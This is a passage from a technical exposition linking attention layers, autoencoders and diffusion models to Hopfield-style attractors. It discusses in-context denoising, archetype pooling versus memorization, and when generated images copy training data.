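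If the patterns are far apart compared with the noise, one update lands very close to the fixed point, so further iteration changes little. For random patterns whose entries have variance 1, Ramsauer and colleagues' bound on the remaining error shrinks exponentially as the number of entries per vector grows.

The derivation also needs patterns of equal length. For example, if the patterns are the numbers 1 and 3, the noise has variance 1 and the measurement is 1.5, the correct probability for 1 is 73%. A softmax of the dot products gives it only 5%, because longer patterns have larger dot products. Scores based on distance would avoid this error. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, point out that many transformers normalize token vectors to a common length before attention, apart from learned scale factors, so the assumption is less artificial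 than it seems.

### Denoising with examples from the prompt

In these examples, the receiver knew every possible signal. Smart and colleagues asked whether an attention layer can learn to denoise when it has to infer the possible signals from its prompt. Each prompt contains clean tokens from one distribution, plus another token from that distribution with noise added. The layer must return the clean version of the noisy token. Every prompt uses a new distribution, so the layer cannot succeed by memorizing tokens from training.

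The clean tokens stand in for the unknown distribution because more of them come from its more likely regions. Smart and colleagues proved that if all tokens lie on a sphere around the origin, one softmax step with $\beta=1/\sigma^2$ converges to the posterior mean as the prompt gets longer. They expect the error from a finite prompt to shrink roughly like one over the square root of the number of tokens. Their bounds on this error depend on the number of dimensions the tokens span, not the number of entries in each token.

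The experiments used vectors with 16 entries, 500 clean tokens per prompt and a training set of 800 prompts. There were three types of data:

- **Subspaces.** The tokens scatter around the origin within a random eight-dimensional subspace. The best guess discards the part of the query outside the subspace and shrinks the rest towards the origin.
- **Spheres.** The tokens spread evenly over an eight-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in a random orientation.
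- **Clusters.** The tokens form eight narrow clusters with random centres at distance 1 from the origin.

In theory, two matrices determine the optimal layer, and both are multiples of the identity. One scales the scores by $\beta$, and the other scales the output by $\alpha$. Training from random weights produced matrices close to this form in all three cases.

For subspaces, the optimum is linear attention, which uses the dot products as weights without a softmax. In theory, $\alpha\beta$ should be $1/3$ at the experiment's noise level, and the trained layer reached 0.327. A softmax layer did about as well by learning a small $\beta$ of 0.19 and a large $\alpha$ of 1.61, because a softmax is almost linear when its scores are small.

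The match was looser for the other two types. The noise variance was 0.1, so theory gives $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=10$ for spheres and for clusters of zero width. On spheres, the learned values differed somewhat from these, but the error on new prompts was almost optimal. On clusters, $\alpha$ was about 1 but $\beta$ was only 5.1. Smart and colleagues mapped the error for many combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and found a long valley of low error, along which raising one and lowering the other changes the error little. The trained layers lay in the same valley as the theoretical optimum. The weights alone therefore don't show very precisely what the layers compute, and the low error on new prompts is better evidence that they approximate the posterior mean.

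Linear attention also did well on spheres but fell behind on clusters, where the layer has to identify the query's cluster. Gabet and colleagues explain this by proving that softmax attention can get arbitrarily close to the optimal error on two clusters, but no network of linear attention layers can.

Two further tests suggest that the weights hold a procedure that works for many distributions. A layer trained on eight-dimensional subspaces lost only a little accuracy on subspaces of other dimensions, provided the prompt was long enough. When Smart and colleagues distorted all prompts with the same invertible matrix but kept the undistorted token as the target, the layers learned weights that undid the distortion.

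### Why retrieving a token would be worse

The clean version of the last token is a new draw from the distribution, so in the subspace and sphere tasks it matches none of the 500 tokens in the prompt. A layer that returned the nearest token would almost certainly be wrong, and which token it returned would depend heavily on the noise. A spurious minimum that blends several tokens has a different drawback, because every query in its basin gets the same answer.

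Smart and colleagues show that the trained layer takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the energy

$$E(s)=\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert s\rVert^2-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_t e^{\beta x_t^Ts},$$

where $s$ is the state and the $x_t$ are the clean tokens. For $\alpha=1$, this is the Hopfield energy without its constant. They illustrate the effect of repeating the step with 20 tokens on a circle of radius 1, noise of variance 10 and $\beta=0.1$. After one step, different queries give different estimates. After 50 steps, the estimates have moved to a common minimum that may be far from the right answer.

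The common endpoint follows from Ramsauer and colleagues' condition for a single fixed point, $\beta\,m_{\max}^2<1$, where $m_{\max}$ is the largest distance from any token to the mean of all the tokens. On the circle this distance is at most 2, so $\beta\,m_{\max}^2$ is at most 0.4. The example is extreme because the noise in each direction is about three times the circle's radius. It illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

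### Repetition that helps

Some iteration can help if the tokens in the prompt are noisy too. Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, split the task into two stages. In the first, each token repeatedly moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a softmax average of all the tokens. Neighbouring tokens pull one another towards regions where clean tokens are common. In the second, the layer takes a single step from the original noisy query, using the cleaned-up tokens as patterns.

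The first stage must stop after about $\beta\sigma^2/2\eta$ steps. With $\beta=20$, $\sigma^2=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, that is 50 steps. If it runs much longer, the tokens collapse together and the estimates can get worse. In tests with two clusters, the error approached the best possible value as the number of steps and the prompt length increased. The final step has to start from the original query because the moved token no longer shows exactly where the measurement was.

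The usual Hopfield iteration, by contrast, holds the patterns fixed and moves only the query. The network in the study has one head, hand-set weights and no feed-forward layers, and the experiments did not examine whether trained transformers do something similar. Depth is not always necessary for noisy prompts, either. Gabet and colleagues constructed a single layer with residual connections that computes the exact posterior mean for two clusters from an infinitely long noisy prompt. The same weights work for any two cluster centres of equal length, as long as the cluster width and noise level stay the same.

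### Noisy copies of something never stored

The deflationary argument is mainly about stored training data. In *Attention over noisy examples*, Alemanno (2026) studied a memory of this kind, where the network stores noisy training examples as patterns but has never stored the right answer.

Each of $K$ archetypes is a random list of $N$ entries, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The network stores $M$ noisy copies of each archetype as keys, without labels for their archetypes. Each entry in a copy matches the archetype with probability $(1+r)/2$. The query is another noisy copy that is not stored. The network takes one softmax average of the stored copies and then the sign of each entry. It generalizes if the result is close to the query's archetype and memorizes if the result is one of the stored copies.

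How much the copies reveal about their archetype depends on their number and quality, which Alemanno combines into

$$\rho=\frac{1-r^2}{Mr^2}.$$

A majority vote among all $M$ copies of an archetype would get a fraction of about $\tfrac12\big[1+\mathrm{erf}(1/\sqrt{2\rho})\big]$ of the entries right. Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. This accuracy is roughly the best the network can do by pooling copies.

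With $N=1000$, $K=100$, $M=16$ and $\rho=0.2$, the memory holds 1,600 copies and $r$ is about 0.49, so a single copy has 74% of its entries right. A majority vote over the 16 copies of an archetype would raise this to almost 99%. The query's dot product with a stored copy averages about 238 (standard deviation 28) if the copy comes from the query's own archetype, and 0 (standard deviation 32) if it comes from another. The value of $\beta$ determines how strongly the softmax favors the copies with higher scores.

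At low $\beta$, the wrong copies together outweigh the right ones, an interference that physicists call crosstalk. With $\beta=0.005$, a typical right copy has $e^{238\beta} \approx 3.3$ times the weight of a typical wrong one. But the wrong copies outnumber the right ones by 99 to 1, so the right ones have only about 3% of the total weight.

At intermediate $\beta$, the right copies have enough weight to determine the result, and that weight is spread fairly evenly among them, so the result is close to a majority vote. At $\beta=0.019$, they have about half the weight, and a right copy that scores one standard deviation above average counts only 1.7 times as much as an average one.

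At high $\beta$, the softmax gives nearly all the weight to the best-matching copy. With $\beta=0.2$, a score one standard deviation above average multiplies the weight by about 250. Alemanno calls this effect "condensation" and shows that it follows the same mathematics as freezing in the random energy model, a simple physical model of a disordered material.

The range in which the network pools copies runs approximately from

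$$\beta_{\text{lo}}=\frac{\ln\!\big[(K-1)(1+\rho)/\rho\big]}{2Nr^2}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\beta_{\text{hi}}=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln M}}{\sqrt{N(1-r^2)}}.$$

At the lower edge, the noise from other archetypes equals the noise that remains because there are only $M$ imperfect copies. At the upper edge, the attention weight concentrates on a few copies. In the example, $\beta_{\text{lo}}=6.39/476\approx0.013$ and $\beta_{\text{hi}}=2.35/27.6\approx0.085$.

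| $\beta$ | Weight on copies of the right archetype | Entries right after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 19% | 93% |
| 0.019 (best) | about 50% | 96% |
| 0.2 | nearly 100% | 77% |

The entries in the last column come from simulations. At the lower edge, the result is already good even though 81% of the weight goes to the wrong archetypes, because that weight is spread over 99 unrelated lists whose contributions largely cancel. At $\beta=0.2$, the network returns a stored copy, which is slightly more accurate than average because it is the one closest to the query. The upper edge is gradual, with three or four copies still contributing at $\beta_{\text{hi}}$.

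The lower edge falls roughly like $1/N$ as the vectors get longer, but the upper edge falls only like $1/\sqrt N$, so the range widens. In simulations with one archetype for every ten entries, the upper edge was four times the lower one at $N=250$ and ten times at $N=4000$.

Within this range, the number of archetypes hardly affects the accuracy of one attention step. With 4,000 entries and $\rho=0.25$, one step got about 95% of entries right for anywhere from 40 to 2,000 archetypes. A network with Hopfield's 1982 quadratic energy fell below 95% at about 60 archetypes and dropped to 69% at 2,000, even though Alemanno gave it the labels and stored the average of each group of copies.

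### One step finds the archetype, repetition finds a copy

Alemanno also ran the update to a fixed point in a network with 4,000 entries, 800 archetypes, 16 copies of each and $\beta=0.012$. When $\rho$ was below about 0.06, so that at least 86% of a single copy's entries were correct, the iteration recovered the archetype exactly. Above that, it ended at a training example. At $\rho=0.25$, one step got 95% of the entries right, while the training example reached by iteration had only about 72% right. Each point averages only 18 queries, so the threshold is approximate, but the difference between the two outcomes is large.

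A likely cause is that small differences in weight grow with each step. The first step gives slightly more weight to the copies nearest the query, so its result resembles them more than the others. Those copies then score higher in the next step, and this repeats until one copy has all the weight. With better copies, the result is so close to the archetype that no single copy gains much of an advantage.

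This complicates Premise 2, that the fixed points are stored patterns. Below the threshold, the premise fails because the attractor is an archetype that the network never stored. Above it, the iteration does end at stored patterns, but a transformer layer applies the update only once. Judging by the fixed points, one might conclude that the network can only memorize, but its output after one update is much closer to the archetype than to any training example. In Smart and colleagues' circle, the one-step output also differs from the fixed point, but there the iteration ends at the opposite extreme, a blend of all the tokens.

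### Images and the use of memorized examples

Real categories don't consist of independent noisy copies of one original, so Alemanno repeated the one-step experiment with MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. The memory held 256 training images from each of ten classes, and the queries were new images, all with only black and white pixels. The network's answer was the class with the most total softmax weight.

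| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one majority-vote image per class | 71% | 62% |
| Best accuracy of the attention step | 90% | 80% |
| $\beta$ at the best accuracy | $2.4\,\beta_{\text{hi}}$ | $2.3\,\beta_{\text{hi}}$ |
| Images effectively pooled, out of 256 | about 3 | about 10 |

Accuracy was highest well beyond the freezing point, where the network pools only a few images that closely resemble the query. People write sevens with and without a crossbar, so the average of all sevens is a poor match for any particular seven. On MNIST, using only the closest training image did equally well. On Fashion-MNIST, pooling a few images was three percentage points more accurate, but that difference was within the variation between samples, and Alemanno chose the best $\beta$ using the test images.

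At this setting, the network looks up training images and returns a near copy of one, yet it correctly classifies most images outside the training set. Whether its output counts as memorized therefore depends on whether one examines the picture or the label.

### What training does to the temperature

In a final experiment, Alemanno trained the keys and $\beta$ by gradient descent. The layer had one key for each training example and had to reconstruct the examples from corrupted versions, without seeing labels or archetypes. When individual copies were fairly noisy, the learned keys that received the most attention became almost identical to training examples.

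The learned $\beta$ was 2.4 to 10 times the value that best recovered the archetypes, and it was beyond the freezing point in 12 of 21 datasets. The trained layer's share of correct entries was therefore up to 15.5 percentage points lower (median 5.5) than that of a layer with the examples as keys and the best $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ by hand after training removed almost all of this gap, so the trained keys were suitable for generalization and the layer memorized because $\beta$ was too high.

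The training task explains the high $\beta$, because the target was always a training example, which is best reconstructed by attending to its own key. In Smart, Bietti and Sengupta's task, the target was a new token from a new distribution, and the same kind of layer learned to blend. The same attention formula can lead to memorization or generalization, depending on the training task. Both experiments used a single layer and simple data, and Alemanno's had only one level of corruption and two datasets per setting. The results therefore don't establish where the heads of a large language model lie between these cases.

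Pooling noisy copies counts as generalization, but it requires much less than a world model. The network sets each entry by a vote among stored copies, so it is no use for an archetype it has no copies of. If the second half of every archetype mirrored the first, a system that had learned this rule could correct some errors in a noisy query by comparing its two halves, even for an archetype it had never encountered. Alemanno's archetypes are random, so the experiment has no rule of this kind for a world model to learn.

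The subspace task comes a little closer, because the layer removes noise that points out of the subspace even when the query is far from every token in the prompt. It therefore uses a regularity of the whole distribution and not just the nearest examples. But it can use only regularities that its single linear formula can express. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta leave open whether several layers could extend the method to more complex data.

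## Autoencoders that turn training examples into attractors

Alemanno's network stored its training examples in an explicit list of keys. Most neural networks have no such list, only weights, and in ordinary attention the stored patterns are the tokens of the current prompt. Experiments on autoencoders show that training can make the examples attractors even without such a list. These experiments are the strongest evidence for interpreting a trained network's attractors as memories.

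An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input $x$, such as an image. Its encoder $E$ turns the input into a list of numbers called the latent code, which is usually much shorter than the input, and its decoder $D$ reconstructs the input from the code. Training brings the reconstruction $F(x)=D(E(x))$ as close as possible to $x$ for every training example.

An autoencoder's output has the same format as its input, so although uses such as compression need only one pass, we can feed the output back in and compute $F(x)$, $F(F(x))$ and so on. This makes the network a dynamical system with fixed points and basins of attraction, like a Hopfield network. But an autoencoder generally has no energy function, so the state is not guaranteed to settle.

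An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so if training succeeds completely, $F(x)=x$ for every training example and each one is a fixed point. Next-token prediction does not require a model to leave its training examples unchanged. Training an autoencoder to reproduce its input does not ensure that the fixed points are stable.

### The stability test

Close to a fixed point $x^*$, one pass multiplies a small deviation $\delta$ by the Jacobian $J$:

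$$F(x^*+\delta)\approx x^*+J\delta.$$

After $t$ passes, the deviation is about $J^t\delta$, so a fixed point is an attractor if all eigenvalues of $J$ are below one in absolute value. If any eigenvalue is above one in absolute value, some deviations grow and it is not an attractor.

In one dimension, the only eigenvalue is the slope. Suppose that the training examples are the numbers $-1$ and $1$. Three simple functions reproduce both perfectly:

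| Function | Slope at ±1 | Repeated passes from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x^3$ | 3 | 0.125, 0.002, towards 0 |
| $(3x-x^3)/2$ | 0 | 0.688, 0.869, 0.975, towards 1 |

All three have zero training error, but only the last has the training examples as attractors. The first returns every number unchanged, so iterating it reveals nothing about the training data. The cube has an attractor at 0, which is a spurious state because 0 was not a training example.

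### Hundreds of photographs as attractors

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained an autoencoder with 10 layers of 1,024 units on 500 ImageNet photographs until the error was below $10^{-8}$. Each photograph was 64 by 64 pixels in colour, or 12,288 numbers, so they computed 12,288 eigenvalues for each one. Every eigenvalue was below one in absolute value, so all 500 photographs were attractors. Other networks stored 2,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 black-and-white photographs from CIFAR-10.

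Iterating the network also recovered the original photograph much more often than chance when noise or coloured squares covered half of the image. In two failures that Radhakrishnan and colleagues illustrate, iteration ended at a different training photograph with similar content.

To look for spurious attractors, the researchers started the network from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise. Every run ended at one of the 500 training photographs. However, 60,000 starting points cannot rule out spurious attractors with small basins in a space with 12,288 dimensions, and some of the researchers' other networks did have spurious attractors.

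The recovery rates were very similar to those of a method that returns the training photograph nearest to the damaged one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that the basins of such large networks are closely related to nearest-neighbour regions, although the two looked quite different in a small two-dimensional example. This autoencoder, when iterated, therefore nearly meets the definition of lookup.

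A memory can also be a cycle instead of a fixed point. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to turn each of 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* into the next one, and the last into the first. When they applied the network repeatedly, starting from random noise, it produced the frames in order. Storing examples as a cycle needed smaller networks. One hidden layer of 512 units could store 100 digits as a single cycle, whereas an autoencoder of the same width needed a depth of 31 to store 99 of them separately.

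### One pass and many passes

The network trained on 2,000 MNIST digits reconstructed 58,000 unseen digits well in a single pass, with an average error of 0.0135. Repeated passes, however, turned the same digits into training examples. As in Alemanno's experiment, the fixed points would give a poor idea of what the network does in normal use.

Researchers disagree about whether good reconstructions of new images count as generalization. Jiang and Pehlevan (2020, *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*) think a network generalizes if it learns the identity function, which returns every input unchanged. They treat attractors as a sign that it has failed to do so. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that the identity function has no test error but requires no training. They suggest that repairing damaged training examples could count as generalization. Neither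 measure shows whether the network has learned anything about what photographs depict, because the identity function does perfectly on the first and a network can do well on the second by returning training data.

### Why training examples become stable

An autoencoder can fit its training images closely without storing all of them as attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks of the same size on the same 100 images, varying the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies). Among networks with a training error below $10^{-5}$, the number of images stored as attractors ranged from 2 to 100. With the activation function $\cos x - x$, gradient descent with momentum produced 2 attractors, while the optimizer Adam produced 100.

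They could prove that training creates an attractor in a special case with one training example $x$ of length one. The network has a hidden layer of $k$ units with activation function $\phi$. Its starting weights are multiples of $x$ and the same for every unit, and training preserves this form. The output is therefore always a multiple of $x$:

$$F(z)=g(s)\,x,\qquad s=x^Tz,\qquad g(s)=k\,u\,\phi(vs),$$

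where $v$ is the weight into each hidden unit and $u$ is the weight out of it. Perfect reconstruction requires $g(1)=1$, or $ku\,\phi(v)=1$. The only eigenvalue that can differ from zero is then

$$g'(1)=\frac{v\,\phi'(v)}{\phi(v)}.$$

For two units with the sigmoid function $\phi(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and all starting weights equal to 1, training ends at $u\approx0.697$ and $v\approx0.929$. The eigenvalue is about 0.263, so each pass near $x$ removes roughly three quarters of the remaining error.

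The same network can reproduce $x$ perfectly without storing it as an attractor. With $v=-2$ and $u\approx4.19$, for example, the eigenvalue is about $-1.76$, so a state close to $x$ moves to the other side of $x$ and ends up further away. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that infinitely many such solutions exist for a broad class of activation functions. Whether $x$ becomes an attractor therefore depends on which solution training reaches. However, the proof assumes starting weights that already contain the training example, while real networks start from random weights.

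Jiang and Pehlevan analysed random starting weights in sigmoid networks so wide that training hardly changes any single weight. For one training example and many layers, they found that the Jacobian is almost the same after training as before. In a two-layer network, its largest singular value (the most by which it can stretch any deviation) starts at about $\tfrac12$, because the sigmoid's slope is at most $\tfrac14$ and the random weights stretch a deviation by a factor of at most about 2. More layers make it smaller. Training moves the fixed point to the example, but the fixed point is stable because the network was already contracting before training.

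With several examples, stability depends on the length (norm) of the input vectors. For inputs with a small norm, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the network is nearly linear. If a linear function, with or without an added constant, leaves two points unchanged, it also leaves every point on the line between them unchanged. A deviation from one example towards another therefore does not shrink, and $n$ examples produce at least $n-1$ eigenvalues equal to one. In simulations with inputs of 10 numbers, training on 2, 5 and 8 examples gave about 1, 4 and 7 eigenvalues near one.

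Long inputs push the sigmoid into its flat regions, where the output hardly responds to small changes. Jiang and Pehlevan calculated that the largest eigenvalue then falls to $\tfrac12$ or less, assuming that all examples have the same length and no two are parallel. In their simulations, the basins also grew with input length, including for MNIST digits. Scaling up every pixel by the same factor can therefore turn training examples into attractors without changing the information in the images.

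### Two kinds of memorization

The 500 photographs contain about 6 million numbers, and the network that stored them has more than 30 million weights. Fumero and colleagues studied networks that have to compress their input much more. They trained 30 convolutional autoencoders, which process images with small sliding filters, on CIFAR, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The bottleneck size $k$, the number of entries in the latent code, ranged from 2 to 512.

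Fumero and colleagues iterated the codes instead of the images. They started with the code of a training image, decoded it, encoded the result, and repeated these two steps until the code stopped changing. They then decoded this attractor and computed its cosine similarity to the closest training image. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two images divided by the product of their lengths, so a value of 1 means the images differ at most in overall brightness. The memorization coefficient is the average of this similarity over the attractors.

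Networks with $k$ between 2 and 16 tended to have high memorization coefficients and high errors on test images. With larger bottlenecks, the test error fell and the attractors looked less like training images. This may be surprising, since a longer code has more room to store details.

A tight bottleneck forces the network to discard most differences between images. With $k=2$, the reconstruction can vary in only two directions around any image, so at most two eigenvalues of the Jacobian differ from zero. The network cannot reproduce even its training images accurately, and repeated passes bring many different inputs to the same few typical outputs. A high coefficient does not prove that these outputs are copies of training images, because a blurred average of many threes can also closely resemble one particular three.

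Fumero and colleagues produced the other kind of memorization by keeping $k$ at 128 and training on fewer images. The memorization coefficient rose as the training set shrank. The network had more than enough capacity to fit every example, as in the experiment with 500 photographs.

| | Excess capacity | Tight bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Error on training images | close to zero | high |
| Why attractors resemble training images | the network can fit each one | the network can produce little variety |
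| What reduces memorization | more training images | a longer code |

The same coefficient can thus indicate overfitting or underfitting, and the training error helps to tell them apart.

Early in training, the network had a single attractor. The number then grew, and the attractors reached from training images and from random noise became more alike. The memorization coefficient was high at first and fell as the network became better at reconstructing test images. This early memorization is probably more like the memorization seen with a tight bottleneck than that seen with excess capacity, since a network with so few attractors cannot have stored its training images separately.

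### Prototypes and coverage

Fumero and colleagues use a bound on the reconstruction error to connect attractors with generalization. Let $z=E(x)$ be the code of a test image, and let $a$ be the attractor closest to $z$. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the decoder's output can change, so that moving a code by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most $L$. Going from the test image to the decoded attractor and from there to the reconstruction gives

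$$\lVert x-F(x)\rVert\;\le\;\underbrace{\lVert x-D(a)\rVert}_{\text{prototype error}}+\underbrace{L\,\lVert z-a\rVert}_{\text{coverage error}}.$$

The prototype error is small if the decoded attractor resembles the test image. The coverage error is small if the attractors are spread densely enough that one lies close to every code. For a prototype error of 3, an $L$ of 2 and a distance of 0.5 between the codes, the reconstruction error is at most 4. (Fumero and colleagues square all three terms but leave out the factor of 2 that squaring a sum requires, so their printed version can fail.)

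The bound explains how a good set of attractors could go with a low test error, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them. The proof never uses the assumption that $a$ is an attractor, so the bound holds for any set of points in the space of codes. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a network could reconstruct every test image perfectly even if the nearest attractors were far away, as the MNIST network nearly did in its single pass.

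### Attractors reached from noise

Fumero and colleagues proposed that attractors reached from noise summarize a model's weights, and they tested this idea on the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They computed attractors from 4,096 random codes. They took 500 test images from each of six collections, including satellite pictures and medical images, and approximated each image's code as a weighted sum of a limited number of attractors.

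On all six collections, the attractors gave a lower error than the same number of random orthogonal codes. When decoded, they looked like textures and geometric patterns rather than recognisable pictures. They therefore seem to work as building blocks for many images, unlike the 500 stored photographs.

Random codes are a weak comparison, however. Even one pass through the decoder and encoder would make them more typical, and the resulting codes might do as well as the attractors. Comparing the attractors with these codes would show whether iterating to a fixed point adds anything.

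The path to an attractor can be more informative than the attractor itself. Fumero and colleagues followed images through a masked autoencoder, a vision model that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and measured how far each path stayed from the attractors of 2,000 ImageNet training images. They used this distance to detect images from four other collections. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, the method wrongly accepted 26% to 30% of images from the other collections. The best of three alternative methods wrongly accepted 31% to 88%, depending on the collection. *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement* (2026) describes a network that uses such paths to predict a correction to the code.

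### Untrained networks have attractors too

Finding an attractor in a trained network is no evidence of memory if the network already had one before training, when its weights were random and contained nothing about the data. Fumero and colleagues found that in an untrained autoencoder with a two-dimensional code, every code they plotted moved towards a single attractor at the origin.

Theorists had reason to expect this. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an "ordered phase" of wide random networks, in which any two inputs become identical as they pass through more layers. In *Randomly initialized autoencoders* (2026), Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues proved a related result for repeated passes through the same autoencoder. Their autoencoders have no constant terms and use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with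 zero. If the weights into a layer of $n$ inputs have variance $\sigma^2/n$ with $\sigma<1$, and the network is wide and deep enough, then with high probability every input converges to zero, the only stable fixed point.

The theorem doesn't cover some networks used in practice, such as ReLU networks initialized with the common choice of $\sigma^2=2$, which is above the range of the proof. Fumero and colleagues also fed random noise through 12 untrained vision models and found that the output always varied less than the input. This suggests contraction but does not establish it, because a network can reduce overall variance and still stretch some directions.

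Even untrained networks can have several attractors with separate basins. In *Random weights of DNNs and emergence of fixed points*, Berlyand, Krupchytskyi and Slavin (2025) simulated untrained networks with two inputs and two outputs. Networks with weights drawn from a normal distribution had one attractor. When the weights came from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, networks with two, three and five layers had two, three and five attractors, respectively, but those with 20 layers had only one.

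The locations of a network's attractors can be evidence of what it has learned, even though their existence and number are not. A network with random weights would not be expected to leave 500 particular photographs unchanged, so training must account for the attractors that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found at those photographs. Berlyand, Krupchytskyi and Slavin show the same contrast on a small scale. They trained a network to move every point inside five circles to the centre of its circle, and the network's five attractors coincided with the centres. The basins extended beyond the circles, so the network also moved points outside the training data to one of the centres.

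## Diffusion models and attractors that were never in the training data

The autoencoders that stored photographs as attractors had enough weights to fit every image. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, show what can happen when there are too many training images for the network to fit them all. In training, a program adds random noise to images, from a trace to enough to erase the picture completely, and the network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, the model reverses this process, starting from pure noise and using the network's estimate at each of many steps to move slightly towards a cleaner image.

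### The energy of a perfect denoiser

Let the training images be $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each a list of $d$ numbers, and suppose that the noise has variance $v$ in every entry. The noisy images $\xi$ then have the probability density

$$p_v(\xi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{(2\pi v)^{d/2}}\,e^{-\lVert \xi-x_i\rVert^2/2v},$$

which is a bell-shaped bump around each training image. If we take $-v\ln p_v$ and drop the terms that do not depend on $\xi$, we get the energy of the continuous Hopfield network for patterns of equal length, with the training images as patterns and $\beta=1/v$. The noise variance is therefore the temperature. Ambrogioni pointed out the connection in *In Search of Dispersed Memories* (2024), and *The Statistical Thermodynamics of Generative Diffusion Models* describes the same energy as a free energy from physics.

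A perfect denoiser would move the image in the direction in which $\ln p_v$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla\ln p_v(\xi)=\frac1v\Big(\sum_i p_i x_i-\xi\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the noisy image came from $x_i$. The weighted average in the brackets is the posterior mean that a single attention step computes. For images of equal length, a perfect denoiser would thus amount to an attention layer with the whole training set as its keys.

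An ordinary Hopfield network keeps $\beta$ fixed while the state moves, but in diffusion the noise variance falls at every step, so $\beta$ rises. The energy starts with one broad basin and ends with a separate well for each distinct training image.

### Why a perfect fit can only copy

With a single training image, the deterministic version of the reverse process shrinks the distance to that image in proportion to $\sqrt v$, so the distance reaches zero when the noise does. With more images, the nearest one gets nearly all the weight once the noise is small compared with the gaps between them. If the training data are the numbers $+1$ and $-1$, for example, the minimum at 0, which blends the two, splits into two minima that move to $\pm1$ as $v$ goes to zero, and every run ends at one of the two training examples.

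A diffusion model that fitted its training objective perfectly would therefore produce nothing new. In the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) concludes that a model must depart from this perfect fit in a structured way to generalize. The structure matters because a network could also depart from it by producing smudges. Pham attributes generalization to limits on what the network can represent and to the way training adjusts it.

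The exact correspondence with a Hopfield network therefore holds only for a model that copies its training data. A real denoising network might not follow the gradient of any energy, since nothing in its design requires it to. Experiments are needed to determine whether it has Hopfield-like attractors.

### Sorting images by their duplicates

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, looked for such attractors by generating many images from each model and searching for duplicates. If an image lies at the bottom of a basin, many different starting points should lead to it, so it should turn up more than once. They sorted the generated images into three kinds:

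| | Copy in the training set | Duplicate among generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | yes | yes |
| Spurious | no | yes |
| Generalized | no | no |

Two images count as duplicates if the distance between them is below a threshold. The distances fell into two groups, one for near-copies and one for everything else, and Pham and colleagues placed the thresholds between the groups by eye. They measured distance by comparing pixels for simple grey images, and used a measure based on the features that an image-recognition network extracts for colour photographs.

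The classification has two weaknesses. If a spurious image with a small basin turns up only once, it counts as generalized. The test also measures novelty but not quality. A model that produced random static would score as fully generalized, because its images would match neither each other nor the training set. Image quality therefore needs a separate check.

### Points on a circle

That check is easy in two dimensions. Pham and colleagues trained small diffusion models on points from a circle of radius 1, so a generated point is good if it lies on or near the circle.

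With 2 training points, the model learned an energy minimum at each one. With 9, it had minima where there was no training point. With 1,000, the generated points lay close to the circle all the way round.

With 9 points, the new minima must come from what the network learned. The perfect denoiser also has blended minima while noise remains, but two patterns share a minimum only if they are less than two standard deviations of the noise apart. Generation stopped at a variance of 0.00001, where that distance is about 0.006, and the average gap between neighbours on the circle was about 0.7. With 1,000 points the average gap is also about 0.006, so even a perfect denoiser would blur many neighbours together. Photographs are usually much too far apart for the final noise to blend, so in image models a continuous set of outputs has to come from the network.

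Pham and colleagues also calculated the energy for an unlimited number of training points. At a distance $R$ from the centre it is, apart from their scaling,

$$E(R)=\tfrac12(R^2+1)-v\ln I_0(R/v)\;\approx\;\tfrac12(R-1)^2,$$

where $I_0$ is a standard function (a modified Bessel function) and the approximation holds for low noise. The angle does not appear in the formula. A point that moves off the circle to $R=1.1$ gains energy of about 0.005 and tends to move back. A point that slides along the circle gains none, so it stays where it ends up.

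The isolated wells have merged into a ring-shaped valley with a level floor. The ring as a whole still attracts nearby states, but no single point on the floor is an attractor, because a state nudged along the valley does not return. Achilli and colleagues proved a similar result for Hopfield networks whose patterns fill a flat surface. The level floor also explains why generalized samples have no duplicates. Runs that start from different noise almost never stop at exactly the same point along the valley.

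### Four collections of images

For real images, Pham and colleagues used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of churches. They trained 38 models on each collection, with training sets ranging from 2 images to the full collection, and generated four times as many images from each model as it was trained on.

With small training sets, nearly all the generated images were copies. As the sets grew, copying gave way to generalized images over the following ranges:

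| Collection | Copying begins to fall | Copying levels off | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 32,000 | 60,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4,000 | 16,000 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 50,000 |
| Churches | 2,000 | 16,000 | 126,227 |

Spurious images were most common in the middle of the transition and became rare again afterwards. At their peak on CIFAR-10, they made up only about 4% of the generated images. When Pham and colleagues generated twice as many images, the share rose to about 6%, as one would expect if some basins are so small that the smaller sample missed them.

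One spurious image showed an aeroplane with a large wing that its closest matches in the training set lacked. Another showed a shirt with one sleeve. The training set had many shirts with two sleeves and many with none.

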